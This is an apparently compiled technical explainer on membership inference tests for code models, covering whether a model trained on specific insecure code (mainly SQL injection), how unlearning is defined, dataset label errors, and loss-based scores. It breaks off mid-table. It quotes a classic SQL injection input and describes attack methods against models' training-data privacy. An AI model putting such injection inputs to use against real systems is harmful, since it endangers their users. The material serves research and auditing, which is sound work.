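# Testing whether a code model was trained on specific insecure code, and whether unlearning removed it

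## What membership inference on insecure code tries to establish

Membership inference means estimating, from a trained model's behaviour, whether a particular sample was in its training data. It began as a way to measure what statistics and models leak about private records, and researchers now also apply it to code models, which are language models that write or complete program code. Developers train these models on files from public repositories, often without disclosing which ones, and some of those files contain security flaws. Membership inference on insecure code tries to establish whether a model was trained on a specific piece of flawed code. If a developer has tried to make the model unlearn that code, researchers can use the same kind of test to look for remaining traces of it.

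Suppose that a public repository holds a function that looks up a user by name, and that it builds its database query by joining strings:

`query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`

If a visitor enters `x' OR 'a'='a` as a name, the query's condition becomes true for every row, and the database returns the whole table. This is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of types of security flaw. MITRE's *CWE-89* entry recommends parameterised queries, which send the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database treats the text only as data.

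Someone who finds this function might ask three questions about a code model, and answering one does not answer the other two. The questions are whether the function was in the model's training data, whether the model writes queries with this flaw, and, if the developer has tried to unlearn the function, whether its influence is gone.

Testers can give a model database tasks and inspect its output without knowing what it was trained on. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* found that models passed 83% of SQL injection tasks on average, so about one attempt in six contained the flaw (Veracode sells code-security tools, and the data are its own). *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found the flaw less often, in 7.2% of one set of model-written code and 3.1% in JavaScript. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code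 Provenance*, found no string-joined SQL in the output of nine open-weight models, compared with 12% of answers on the programming forum Stack Overflow. The models used parameterised queries in 88% of cases, and the human answers did so in 50%. That comparison relies on pattern-matching detectors and at most sixteen human answers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

A model can therefore have trained on the string-joining function and still write the safe version nearly every time. A model trained without this function may also write the same flaw, because many other repositories contain it. The problem extends beyond old models and SQL. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran code from 32 models against attack inputs for 31 types of flaw. Newer models did better in absolute terms, but the newest flagship in each of the seven families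 still produced working but insecure code in 13% to 28% of single attempts.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removing the influence of training data from suppressing outputs. A filter that blocks string-joined SQL would make the model's output safer but leave the influence of a specific insecure function in the training data on the weights unchanged. Completely removing that one function's influence, on the other hand, might not change how often the model writes injectable queries.

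### Token probabilities and loss

A code model processes text as tokens, short pieces such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a variable name. At each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To score an existing piece of code, a tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually follows, takes logarithms, averages them and reverses the sign. For a sample x of n tokens:

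loss(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Low loss means the model gave the text high probability. JetBrains explains in *Our Research on Membership Inference Attacks and Preventing Privacy Leaks* that the loss uses logarithms because the product of many probabilities soon becomes too small to compute with reliably, whereas their logarithms can be added. Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which corresponds roughly to the number of likely options at each step.

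Suppose four consecutive tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The loss is 0.83 (using natural logarithms) and the perplexity is about 2.3. The token with probability 0.1 contributes more than two thirds of the loss, so a single odd variable name can dominate the score of a short snippet.

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss on the training data, so low loss is evidence of membership. It is weak evidence on its own, because almost any code model will give high probability to the tokens of `SELECT * FROM`, whichever repositories it was trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) explains that scores which ignore each sample's difficulty cannot reliably separate easy-to-predict non-members from hard-to-predict members. The problem is worse for code, and the survey *Pretraining Data Exposure in Large Language Models* (Tong, Sun and Nguyen,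 2026) attributes a high rate of false positives on code to its regular structure.

### The membership game

Researchers define the task as a game, which fixes what a correct answer is and what the tester may use. The version in Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, runs as follows, with "tester" in place of their "adversary":

1. A challenger draws a training set D from some distribution of samples and trains a model f on it.
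2. The challenger flips a coin. On one side, the challenger picks a sample x from D (a member); on the other, the challenger draws a fresh x from the same distribution that is not in D (a non-member).
3. The challenger hands x to the tester, who can query f.
4. The tester computes a score A(x) and answers "member" if A(x) > τ, where τ is a threshold.
5. The tester wins if the answer matches the coin.

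The simplest score is the negative loss, which is higher for text the model predicts well. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) describes the threshold τ as the tester's control over error, with a higher τ producing fewer false accusations but missing more members.

Jónsson (2026), in *Evaluating SURP MIA performance on code samples*, restates the membership inference game for code models and gives the tester no access to the distribution behind the training set. This is closer to a real audit, where nobody outside the developer can draw fresh samples from that distribution. Members and non-members must still come from the same distribution. Otherwise, if all the members are old files and all the non-members are recent ones, a tester can win just by telling old code from new.

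A real audit also has no coin flip to decide membership. The tester has one function with an unknown history and must use error rates measured on other samples whose history is known. This affects how much a positive result can mean. *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (2026), which applies the same definition to student assignments, takes a positive classification to indicate that the model has "seen" or memorised the code. The game supports only the narrower conclusion that the score passed a threshold that some proportion of non-members would also pass.

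### AUC and error rates

Two measures describe how well a score separates members from non-members. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the test classifies as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it classifies as members. The ten snippets below have invented scores for illustration. Each row gives the TPR and FPR if the tester sets the threshold just low enough to include that snippet.

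| Snippet | Score (−loss) | True status | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.31 | non-member | 0% | 20% |
| B | −0.42 | member | 20% | 20% |
| C | −0.55 | member | 40% | 20% |
| D | −0.63 | member | 60% | 20% |
| E | −0.71 | non-member | 60% | 40% |
| F | −0.80 | member | 80% | 40% |
| G | −0.94 | member | 100% | 40% |
| H | −1.10 | non-member | 100% | 60% |
| I | −1.35 | non-member | 100% | 80% |
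| J | −1.62 | non-member | 100% | 100% |

Five members and five non-members make 25 pairs. The member scores higher in 18 of them, which gives a respectable-looking AUC of 0.72. But the highest score belongs to snippet A, a non-member (perhaps a piece of boilerplate), so a tester who tolerates no false positives identifies no members. At a false positive rate of 20%, the tester identifies three of the five members.

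The pattern in the invented numbers also appears in real results. When Carlini and colleagues applied the plain loss score to an image classifier, it reached a balanced accuracy of 60%. Among the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, which the score ranks as the most likely members, its predictions were right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, they were always right. Because the score was good at identifying non-members but nearly useless for identifying members, they recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1%, where the loss score found no members.

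The TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1%, is the relevant figure for an accusation about one specific function. It is also hard to measure, since an FPR of 0.1% requires at least a thousand known non-members and preferably many more. Jónsson reports the TPR at an FPR of 5%, a looser standard under which one in twenty non-member files is misclassified as a member.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

To unlearn data, a developer first divides the training set D into a forget set F, the data whose influence they want to remove, and a retain set R, which is everything else. Exact unlearning produces a model with the same probability distribution as one trained from the start on R alone. The definition uses distributions because training is random, so two runs on identical data give different weights. Retraining without F meets this definition by construction, but *Causal Routing for Unlearning*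 (2026) calls such retraining computationally intractable for large language models.

Approximate unlearning edits the trained model instead. A typical method continues training on a combined objective, in which one term works against the model's fit to F and another preserves its performance on R. How close the result must come to retraining depends on the chosen measure of distance. One common choice requires, for every set S of possible models,

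Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. With ε and δ at zero this is exact unlearning. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) accepts that several distances are reasonable and insists on the fixed point: the baseline is always a model retrained on D without F.

This definition is narrower than many people expect. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that it covers only the knowledge a model gained because F was in the training data. If the retrained model would predict an example correctly, the unlearned model should too. In the database case, a retrained model may still complete the query by joining strings because many other training files do so, and an unlearned model that does the same has not failed. The paper proposes calling this goal "untraining" and keeping "unlearning"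 for a different problem. Getting a model to stop writing injectable queries is a larger task than removing one function.

### Three meanings of "vulnerable"

The literature on this subject uses "vulnerable" in conflicting senses. In security, vulnerable code has a flaw that an attacker can exploit, like the string-joined query. "Insecure code" is a less ambiguous term for this.

Vulnerability prediction models take a function as input and predict whether it has a flaw, and they need not be able to write code. A membership test on one of these models tries to determine whether a given function was among its training examples.

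In privacy research, a vulnerable sample is one whose membership is easy to infer, regardless of what it contains. The word also applies to whole models. JetBrains, for example, describes fine-tuned models as more vulnerable than pretrained ones because developers train them on much smaller datasets, often in several passes.

The database function is vulnerable in the security sense but probably not in the privacy sense, because near-copies exist in so many repositories that its loss would be low whether or not the model was trained on it. A secure function with an unusual long constant could easily be vulnerable only in the privacy sense. The card for one released code model, which FriendliAI hosts, lists research on "vulnerability-oriented membership inference" among its uses, but it is unclear from the phrase alone which sense is meant.

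### What the tester can see

A tester with the least access sees only the text a model generates, but can still prompt it with the opening lines of the function and compare the continuation with the original. *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025) treats each sample as a pair, a prefix and its expected completion. Comparing text alone misses many members, since a large model may produce a correct completion in different words. Some methods add shadow models, which the tester trains on known data to learn how members and non-members differ. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025) lists CodeMI as one that does this for completion models. Shadow models that approximate a large commercial system are expensive to train, and small ones often fail to reproduce its behaviour.

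A tester who can see token probabilities can compute the loss directly, and most published scores assume this access. *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* calls it black-box, Jónsson calls it grey-box, and other authors use "black-box" for access to output text alone, so results under the same label may not be comparable. Access to the weights adds gradients and internal representations, both of which Tong and colleagues list as possible signals.

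A tester with access to the training corpus does not need to infer membership and can search for the code directly, after deciding what counts as a match. Jónsson labeled 100,000 Java files by searching The Stack V2, the public corpus used to train both models in the study. Files counted as members if their SHA-256 hash (a fingerprint of the exact contents) matched that of a file in the corpus. Non-members had neither an exact match nor a near-duplicate, defined as an estimated overlap of at least 0.7 in short character sequences. An exact hash alone would miss a copy of the database function with one changed space.

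Even a perfect search of the corpus can show only what it contained, not whether the model writes injectable queries or whether unlearning succeeded. A developer who has the corpus, and so already knows a function was in it, may therefore still compute the function's membership score after unlearning to check whether it matches the score from a model retrained without that function.

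## Choosing the insecure code and isolating the flaw in it

No published paper appears to define a "vulnerability-oriented" membership test. The model card that uses the phrase, which FriendliAI hosts, does not define it. The card names Gotcha as the tool that selected the code to unlearn, but *Gotcha! This Model Uses My Code!* (2023) presents Gotcha as a membership attack on code completion models in general. The paper with the closest title, *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025), covers vulnerability prediction models, not models that write code.

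To test whether a code model was trained on a particular security flaw, testers have to assemble a test from existing parts. They need insecure code with reliable labels, comparable code that the model never saw, and a score that responds to the flaw and not to the ordinary code around it.

### Where the insecure code comes from

Most collections of real insecure code start from security fixes. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu et al., 2024) describes the usual method. Researchers gather commits (recorded changes to a repository) that fix known flaws, from sources such as the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue of publicly reported flaws. For every function that such a commit changed, they label the earlier version insecure and the later version safe. This method takes little work, and each pair of flawed and fixed functions comes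 with a date and a project.

Labeling code from security fixes also assumes that a fix changes only insecure functions, which is often false. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, trace one case in zstd, Facebook's compression library. A commit fixing a reported flaw changed four functions, and BigVul, a widely used dataset, labels all four as insecure. The commit only added debugging messages to three of them. Before the fix, the fourth did not check that the output buffer still had room, and when Zhang and Chen ran the old version on a suitable input, it wrote one byte past the buffer's end. A tester who picked one of the other three from BigVul would be testing for harmless code.

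How often this happens depends heavily on the dataset. The table compares two kinds of audit. In the first, people read a sample of functions labelled insecure, along with the commits and bug reports behind them. In the second, Zhang and Chen had an AI agent rebuild the old programs and try to trigger the flaw in each of the 35,849 functions labelled insecure in three datasets.

| Dataset | Labels judged correct by readers, as Ding and colleagues report | Labels confirmed by running the code, in Zhang and Chen |
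|---|---|---|
| Devign | 24% | – |
| BigVul | 25% | 40% |
| CrossVul | 48% | – |
| CVEfixes | 52% | – |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 56% |
| PrimeVul | 86% or 92%, depending on the labelling rule | 92% |
| SVEN (labelled by hand) | 94% | – |

The two columns reflect different standards. Zhang and Chen accept any real defect in the function, even one not in the original report, which may help to explain their higher figure for BigVul. A label they could not confirm may still be correct. For DiverseVul they found positive grounds to reject 11% of the labels and left 32% undecided, whereas for BigVul they rejected 43%. Zhang and Chen then reviewed a random sample themselves, without seeing the agent's decisions, and agreed with at least 90% of the confirmations in each dataset.

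PrimeVul, a dataset by Ding and colleagues, is a sensible starting point because it has stricter rules for labeling a function insecure. It accepts a function if the security commit changed no other function, or if the NVD description mentions the function by name. It also accepts a function if the description mentions its file and the commit changed nothing else in that file. These rules leave 6,968 insecure functions, mostly from commits that older datasets had already collected. They tend to exclude flaws whose repair touched many functions.

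If there are only a few candidates, a tester can also run the code. The agent in Zhang and Chen's audit took about 20 minutes on each function, and the audit cost $60,000, or less than two dollars per function. Zhang and Chen also give a reason to take the text from the original repository instead of the dataset. One BigVul entry has only 23 lines of a 129-line function, and the flaw is in the missing part.

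Static analysers can also point to flaws that nobody has reported or fixed. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the Draper dataset, whose creators ran static analysers and had security experts turn the warnings into labels. Another dataset, D2A, compares the warnings before and after a code change. If a warning disappears after a fix, the fix probably dealt with it, so the warning is more likely to mark a real flaw, and the changed code provides a fixed version. The same review describes CleanVul, which uses a language model to rate each change from 0 to 4 for how likely it is to fix a flaw. This filters out test updates and tidying.

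For SQL built by joining strings, an analyser's warning and a quick reading of the code may be enough to confirm the flaw. A missing check is harder to confirm, because the analyser can detect it only if its rules cover when that check is needed.

A tester who wants only one type of flaw also relies on the CWE number, which can be wrong. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, compared the NVD's label with the evidence in the code for 15,556 reported flaws. The label matched the evidence exactly in 49.7% of cases, was a defensible alternative in another 31.4%, since CWE categories overlap, and contradicted the evidence in 3.6%. The tool that produced these figures picked the right label for 85 of 100 hand-checked flaws, so some of the mismatches are probably its own mistakes. In one clear error, an encryption routine could reuse a number meant to be used once,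 but the NVD labelled the flaw as exposure of sensitive information, which is its consequence. Labels were more precise in groups with many injection flaws than in groups dominated by memory errors, so they are more reliable for collecting CWE-89 examples than for collecting buffer overflows.

### Finding copies

A function can be in the training data even if its repository is not, because programmers copy code and fork projects. Duplicates are also common within the datasets. *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) cites an audit by Croft and colleagues that found duplication rates between 17% and 99% in four datasets. When Ding and colleagues divided existing datasets into training and test sets, up to 18.9% of the insecure test functions had a copy in the training set that was identical except for any differences in spacing. DiverseVul had already been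 deduplicated by comparing hashes, but 3.3% of its insecure test functions still had copies, mainly because of differences in spacing.

PrimeVul removes all spaces, tabs and line breaks before hashing, so it catches copies that differ only in whitespace, but not a copy with a renamed variable. *An Exploratory Study Into Polarized Augment Calibration for Membership Inference* found that membership scores on three code models detected near-copies almost as well as exact members. If a supposed non-member has a near-copy in the corpus, a tester will count a justified high score as a false positive. Excluding near-duplicates, as Jónsson did, is therefore better than relying on an exact hash.

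Some copies also carry contradictory labels. Zhang and Chen pooled three datasets and found that, ignoring comments and spacing, 10.5% of the distinct functions labelled insecure also appeared with a "not vulnerable" label. A tester has to settle these cases by hand or drop them. Otherwise the same code may be used as a flawed candidate in one place and as safe code in another.

### Choosing the non-members

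The non-members should be insecure code that resembles the candidates in everything except membership.

Date is the hardest property to match. Code written after the model's training cut-off cannot be in the training corpus, but it is newer than the candidates. Much of the code from the candidates' own years was public and may be in the corpus. If the corpus is open, the tester can search for older code that isn't in it. The Stack v2, for example, excludes code under restrictive licences, so older projects with such licences could supply non-members of the right age, though they may differ in other ways. A developer who plans an audit before training can do much better by setting aside a random share of the insecure functions and never training on them.

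PrimeVul splits its data by date, training flaw detectors on older code and testing them on newer code. A membership test should not copy that split, because its members and non-members need to be the same age. It should still follow PrimeVul in keeping all functions from one commit in the same set. Developers often repair the same mistake in several places at once, so splitting a commit can put near-copies in both the member and non-member groups.

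The tester should also match members and non-members on language, length and project. On Java files, the study of Polarized Augment Calibration found that performance varied considerably with file properties and was best on small to medium files, so a test with short members and long non-members could measure size instead of membership. Project matters because datasets draw heavily on a few sources. Linux and Chrome supply 37% of the functions in Zhang and Chen's corrected collection. If most of the members come from Linux and the non-members do not, a high score may only reflect the model's familiarity with kernel code.

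A less obvious property to match between members and non-members is how long the flaw survived before it was fixed. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) searched a training corpus for the buggy and fixed versions of Java statements. Bugs had lasted 14,152 commits on average when only the buggy version was in the corpus, and 4,735 when neither version was. Long-lived bugs have more time to spread into copies and into the corpus, and they may also look the most like normal code. Unless the non-member flaws survived for similar periods, a tester can mistake this resemblance to normal code for evidence of membership.

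### Why a file's score says little about its flaw

Even with well-matched non-members, a high membership score for a whole file is weak evidence about the flaw in it. Suppose a file has 600 tokens, 15 of which are in a line that builds an SQL query by joining strings. If training on that line raised its total log-probability by 3 and changed nothing else, the file's average loss per token would fall by 3/600, or 0.005. Average loss is likely to differ by far more than that between unrelated files.

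It is just as easy to make the opposite error and conclude that a model trained on the flawed file when it trained only on the repaired one. Such a model has seen 585 of the 600 tokens, so it will probably give the flawed file a low loss too. Scoring a single function helps, but not enough. PrimeVul contains 5,480 flawed/fixed pairs, selected so that the two versions share at least 80% of their text. A membership score on the full function mostly measures that shared text, so it cannot show which version the model saw.

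### Comparing the flawed lines with the fixed lines

The shared text drops out if the tester scores only the lines that differ. Let c be the code before the first changed line, which is the same in both versions. The basic quantity is

D = log p(flawed lines | c) − log p(fixed lines | c)

where each term adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in those lines. A positive D means that the model finds the flawed version more likely in this place.

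A positive D may only reflect how common string-joined queries are. A reference model, which trained on neither version, gives an estimate of that general preference. The tester then repeats the calculation on control pairs, which are flawed/fixed pairs that the target model never saw, matched in the ways described above. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take both versions from the repository, and confirm that the fix removes a real flaw.
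2. Compute D with the target model and D with the reference model, using the same context.
3. Subtract the reference model's D from the target model's D. Call the result Δ.
4. Compute Δ for each control pair, and find the mean and standard deviation.
5. Express the candidate's Δ as a distance from the control mean, in standard deviations. This is its z-score.

The next table works through steps 2 and 3 for one pair, again with invented numbers.

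| | Flawed lines | Fixed lines | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | −6.0 | −9.0 | 3.0 |
| Reference model | −8.0 | −9.5 | 1.5 |
| Target minus reference | 2.0 | 0.5 | Δ = 1.5 |

The target model gives the flawed lines about 20 times the probability of the fixed ones (e³), which looks like strong evidence. But the reference model also prefers them, by a factor of about 4.5, so half of D reflects how common the flaw is. If the control pairs have a mean Δ of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.9, then

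z = (1.5 − 0.2) / 0.9 ≈ 1.4

This is too weak to show that the model trained on the flawed version. If the controls follow a normal distribution, about 7% of pairs that the model never saw would score at least as high. A false positive rate of 1% would require a Δ of about 2.3. Extreme values may be more common in real scores than in a normal distribution, so it is safer to count how many controls score higher than the candidate. With 50 controls, though, this count cannot establish a false positive rate much below 2%.

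The choice of reference model can determine the result. Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested three families of open models, StarCoder2, Mellum and SmolLM3, all trained on code from The Stack v2. None could serve as the reference for another on a function from that corpus, because the subtraction might cancel the training effect the tester is looking for. An older model whose training ended before the flawed code existed avoids this problem, but it may be worse at programming in general, in which case Δ partly measures the difference in skill. The controls correct for that difference if it is about the same for every pair.

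Models also split text into tokens differently, which is a reason to compare total log-probabilities between models rather than per-token averages. More refined scores can replace plain log-probability in this procedure, but they need the same controls.

### Unequal lengths, missing checks and models that saw both versions

A fix often needs more tokens than the flaw. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so the total log-probability tends to favour the shorter version. Suppose the flawed lines in the example have 12 tokens and the fixed lines have 20. The target model's average log-probability per token is then −0.50 for the flawed lines and −0.45 for the fixed ones, so the fixed lines have the higher average even though the flawed lines have the higher total.

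Subtracting the reference model removes much of this problem, because both models score the same two texts. In the example, the difference between the models favours the flawed version whether the tester uses totals or averages. The spread of Δ is still likely to grow with the number of tokens, so the control pairs should have similar lengths on both sides. If totals and averages still give different answers after these corrections, the tester should treat the result as unresolved.

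Many flaws consist of something that is absent, like the capacity check in zstd. The flawed version then has no lines to score. Its log-probability would be 0, since empty text has a probability of 1, and D would be positive for every model. One solution is to continue to the point where the two versions meet again. If A is the shared code before the gap, C the missing check and B the next line that both versions contain, the comparison becomes

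D = log p(B | A) − log p(C, B | A)

The fixed version is still longer, so D remains biased towards the flaw, and its size is meaningful only when compared with D for other omissions. The tester can instead compare only the first token where the versions differ, using one token from each. This removes the bias but leaves very little evidence, especially when the check begins with a common word like `if`. In either case, the control pairs should also be omissions.

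Some flaws cannot be located within a single function. Risse and colleagues, cited by Zhang and Chen, checked BigVul and DiverseVul by hand and found 104 functions that were truly insecure. They judged that none could be recognised as insecure from its text alone, because the danger depended on how other code called the function or what data reached it. The paired comparison can still show whether the model favours the text from before the fix, but not whether that text is insecure. That depends on the original project, because the same text might be harmless in another program.

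The third difficulty is that the model may have trained on both versions. Repositories and forks preserve old code, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues cite a finding that 17% of the files in The Stack v2 had a newer version available, of which about 17% were bug fixes. Roughly 3% of the files were therefore missing at least one bug fix. Training on both versions may raise the probability of both, which leaves D close to where it started. A low Δ therefore does not show that the flawed version was absent from the training data.

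The first two entries in the bottom row of the table above, 2.0 and 0.5, show how much more probability the target model gives to each version than the reference model does. If both numbers are well above their values for the controls, exposure to both versions is a plausible explanation even when Δ is near zero. If only the first is high, the evidence suggests exposure to the flawed version. Reading the two numbers separately loses part of the benefit of pairing, because both will also be higher if the target model is simply better at predicting the project's code.

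### What exposure to bugs does to the comparison

*Model See, Model Do?* provides the most direct evidence on whether training affects such comparisons. Al-Kaswan and colleagues used 16,899 pairs from ManySStuBs4J, a collection of Java bugs that developers introduced and repaired within a single statement. Most are ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong variable, operator or number, and not all are security flaws. The results therefore show how exposure affects comparisons of small code changes in general, and apply to insecure code only by analogy.

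To establish exposure, the researchers searched The Stack v2 with a tool called Data Portraits, because they considered membership inference from model behaviour too unreliable. The tool stores compact fingerprints of 50-character sequences, taken at every fiftieth character of each file, ignoring spaces and line breaks. A query needs at least 99 characters to be sure of containing one complete stored sequence, so the researchers extended short statements with code from both sides. They counted a version as seen if its match score was at least 90%. The fingerprints have a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

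That low rate does not cover every kind of search error. In a 99-character query centred on a 30-character statement, a matching sequence may include only about half of the statement. If the bug and its fix differ only in the other half, the match fits both, and the search will record both versions as seen when only one was there. Some pairs in the "both" group below may be errors of this kind.

The table shows the size of each exposure group and the preferences of one model, StarCoder2-7B, under two scores. One score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the exponential of the average log-probability. The other is the minimum probability, which is the probability of the least likely token in the statement.

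| Found in the corpus | Pairs | Share | Fix preferred, geometric mean | Fix preferred, minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 67% | 57% | 76% |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 13% | 51% | 73% |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 62% | 68% |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 44% | 78% |

Two thirds of the pairs were absent from the corpus, and fixes without their bugs were twice as common as bugs without their fixes. For someone testing for flawed code, it matters more that 2,169 of the 3,278 bugs the search found were in the corpus together with their fix. A model trained on one of these bugs was therefore usually trained on its fix too.

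By the geometric mean, the model favours the fix most often when the corpus contained only the fix and least often when it contained only the bug, as exposure would predict. The difference is 18 percentage points. But a tester who inferred from a preference for the bug that the corpus contained only the bug would catch just 56% of the pairs in that group, and would wrongly flag 43% of the pairs with neither version in the corpus. Without a reference model and controls, the direction of the preference is close to useless as evidence about a single function.

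Part of the 18-point difference may also come from length. The fix was longer than the buggy version, measured in StarCoder2's tokens, in 59% of the fix-only pairs and 48% of the bug-only pairs. The groups also differed in how long the bugs survived, and the study does not match them on either factor.

The minimum probability, by contrast, favours the fix in every group, which the researchers take as a sign that it captures something fundamental about correct code. However, it favours the fix more often after exposure to the bug alone (78%) than after exposure to the fix alone (68%), the reverse of what training should do. SmolLM3 shows the same reversal, at 79% and 72%. The score is therefore a bad choice for detecting membership.

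The results for Mellum deserve less weight. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean, so the two scores must rank every pair the same way, but their reported preferences differ. In the groups with both versions or neither, Mellum's figures are identical to StarCoder2-7B's on six of the seven scores, which suggests an error in the tables.

The researchers also had the models write code. They supplied up to 2,048 tokens of the code before each statement, drew five completions and counted exact matches. In every exposure group, the completions reproduced the bug more often than the fix. The rate of bugs was highest after exposure to the bug alone. Exposure to the fix alone increased the rate of fixes only modestly in StarCoder2 and hardly at all in SmolLM3. The minimum probability, by contrast, favours fixes in the same pairs.

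Al-Kaswan and colleagues attribute this conflict to sampling: the learned probabilities favour the fix, but the random choice of tokens can still produce the bug. A simpler explanation may be that the chance of generating a statement depends on the product of all its token probabilities, while the minimum reports only one of them. A fix with no very unlikely token can still have a lower total probability than a shorter bug. That would also explain why the geometric mean, which uses every token but corrects for length, falls between the other two results. The total log-probability in D is the quantity most closely related to what a model writes.

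The models' preference also depended on the type of bug. For wrong operators, all the models preferred the fix regardless of what they had seen. For changed numbers, the preference moved towards the bug when only the bug was in the corpus. For changed unary operators, such as "not", they preferred the bug even after seeing only the fix. Control pairs with a different type of flaw could therefore give a misleading mean, so the controls for a string-joined query should be other string-joined queries.

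### Memorisation scores on security datasets

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, looked for signs of memorisation without searching a corpus or comparing versions. They assume that a slight change to an example will make a model fail abruptly if it memorised the example, but not if it learned the underlying pattern. They tested eight open code models on 19 datasets, six of them for detecting security flaws.

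For those six, the researchers asked each model about a piece of code, renaming more of the code's variables at each of five levels. They took three answers at each level and measured how far the answers were from the correct one. The sensitivity score is the largest drop in performance from one level to the next.

CVEfixes scored below 0.1 for all eight models, while the other five datasets (VulDetectBench, VulnPatchPairs, Devign, ReVeal and DiverseVul) mostly scored between 0.4 and 0.8. This was unexpected because researchers had long suspected that many models were trained on CVEfixes. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models have learned general patterns of insecure code and do not rely on memory of specific cases.

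The scores do not establish that. The researchers point out that they did not know what most of the models had trained on, and that renaming variables may be too mild a change to disturb a memorised example. They also suggest that heavy duplication may make a model tolerant of small changes to a memorised text, in which case a low score would be a sign of repeated exposure. A high score is ambiguous too, because a model that never learned the pattern may also fail when the names change.

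Another explanation for the low scores is that a model has a sensitivity of zero if it gives the same answer to every question, right or wrong. This is a realistic concern for security datasets, since Ding and colleagues found that models they had trained to detect flaws labelled both versions as safe in more than 80% of PrimeVul's pairs. Memorisation alone also doesn't easily explain the contrast between the datasets, because CVEfixes and DiverseVul both come from public security fixes.

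The method is more fundamentally limited as a membership test because it scores a model's answers about code. A model can train on a function's text without ever seeing it labelled "insecure", and its answers may then give no evidence of that training. Renaming variables throughout a function also leaves the flaw in place, so the score cannot separate memory of the flaw from memory of the rest of the function. At least one of the eight models, StarCoder, was trained on The Stack v2, and a direct search of that dataset could show which CVEfixes functions it contained, and in which version.

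## Scores computed from the probabilities a model gives to code

Most published membership scores are computed from the probabilities that the model gave to each token of a sample. They differ in which tokens they count and what they compare the probabilities with. The older scores were made for ordinary text, and several groups have since adapted them to code, where the grammar of the programming language determines many of the tokens. By the usual convention, a higher score suggests that the sample was in the training data.

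### Scores made for ordinary text

The simplest score is the negative loss, which takes one run of the model to compute, but conventional or repetitive text also scores high. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) examined the samples with the lowest perplexity among 200,000 generated by GPT-2. Some were texts like the MIT licence, which occurs thousands of times in the training data. Many others had a high likelihood even though the model had not memorised them.

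The same paper introduced several corrections. One divides the loss by the size of the sample after compression with zlib, a standard compression program:

s_zlib(x) = −loss(x) / zlib(x)

*Ethicist* (2023) gives a variant, the compressed length divided by the perplexity. Repetitive text compresses well, so its low loss counts as weaker evidence of training. The score needs only one run of the model, and the compression takes little compute.

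The correction works poorly on code for two reasons. First, compression detects repetition within a sample, but much of code's predictability comes from conventions shared with millions of other files. A standard loop that occurs once in a file compresses poorly, but any code model predicts it well. Second, the loss is an average per token, while the compressed size grows with the length of the sample, so longer samples get higher scores regardless of what the model was trained on.

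Another correction compares the model with a reference model:

s_ref(x) = −loss_target(x) / loss_reference(x)

If both models give the sample a high probability, the ratio stays near −1. If only the target model does, the ratio moves towards zero. The tester needs token probabilities from both models and one run of each. According to *Ethicist*, the reference can be a model trained on different data or a much smaller one trained on the same data. A smaller model is useful only if it memorised less than the target. StarCoder2-3B, the obvious small reference for StarCoder2-7B, might not meet this condition. *AST-PAC* (Koohestani, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) found that loss separated members from non-members almost equally well on the two models (AUCs of 0.622 and 0.634), so dividing one loss by the other might cancel most of the signal.

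Min-K% needs no reference model. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, and that a text from the training data contains fewer of them. Their score averages only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

s_Min-K%(x) = (1/|M|) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the set M of those tokens

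Min-K% Prob averages the log-probabilities of the K% of tokens the model found least likely. Like the loss, it takes one run of the model and the probability of each token. With K set to 20, it had an average AUC of 0.72 over five models on Wikipedia pages, compared with 0.67 for loss, 0.66 for comparison with a smaller reference model and 0.65 for zlib. The pages treated as training data were from before 2017, and those treated as unseen were about events from 2023 onwards, so all four figures may partly reflect the age of the text rather than whether the model was trained on it.

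### A short example

The Python function `def find(name): return db.run(Q + name)` shows the difference between loss and Min-K%. `Q` holds the beginning of an SQL query, and joining `name` to it creates the injection flaw. The probabilities in the table are invented, on the assumption that training on the function doubles the probability of six tokens and leaves the others unchanged.

| Token | Probability before training on it | Probability after |
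|---|---|---|
| `def` | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| `find` | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| `(` | 0.99 | 0.99 |
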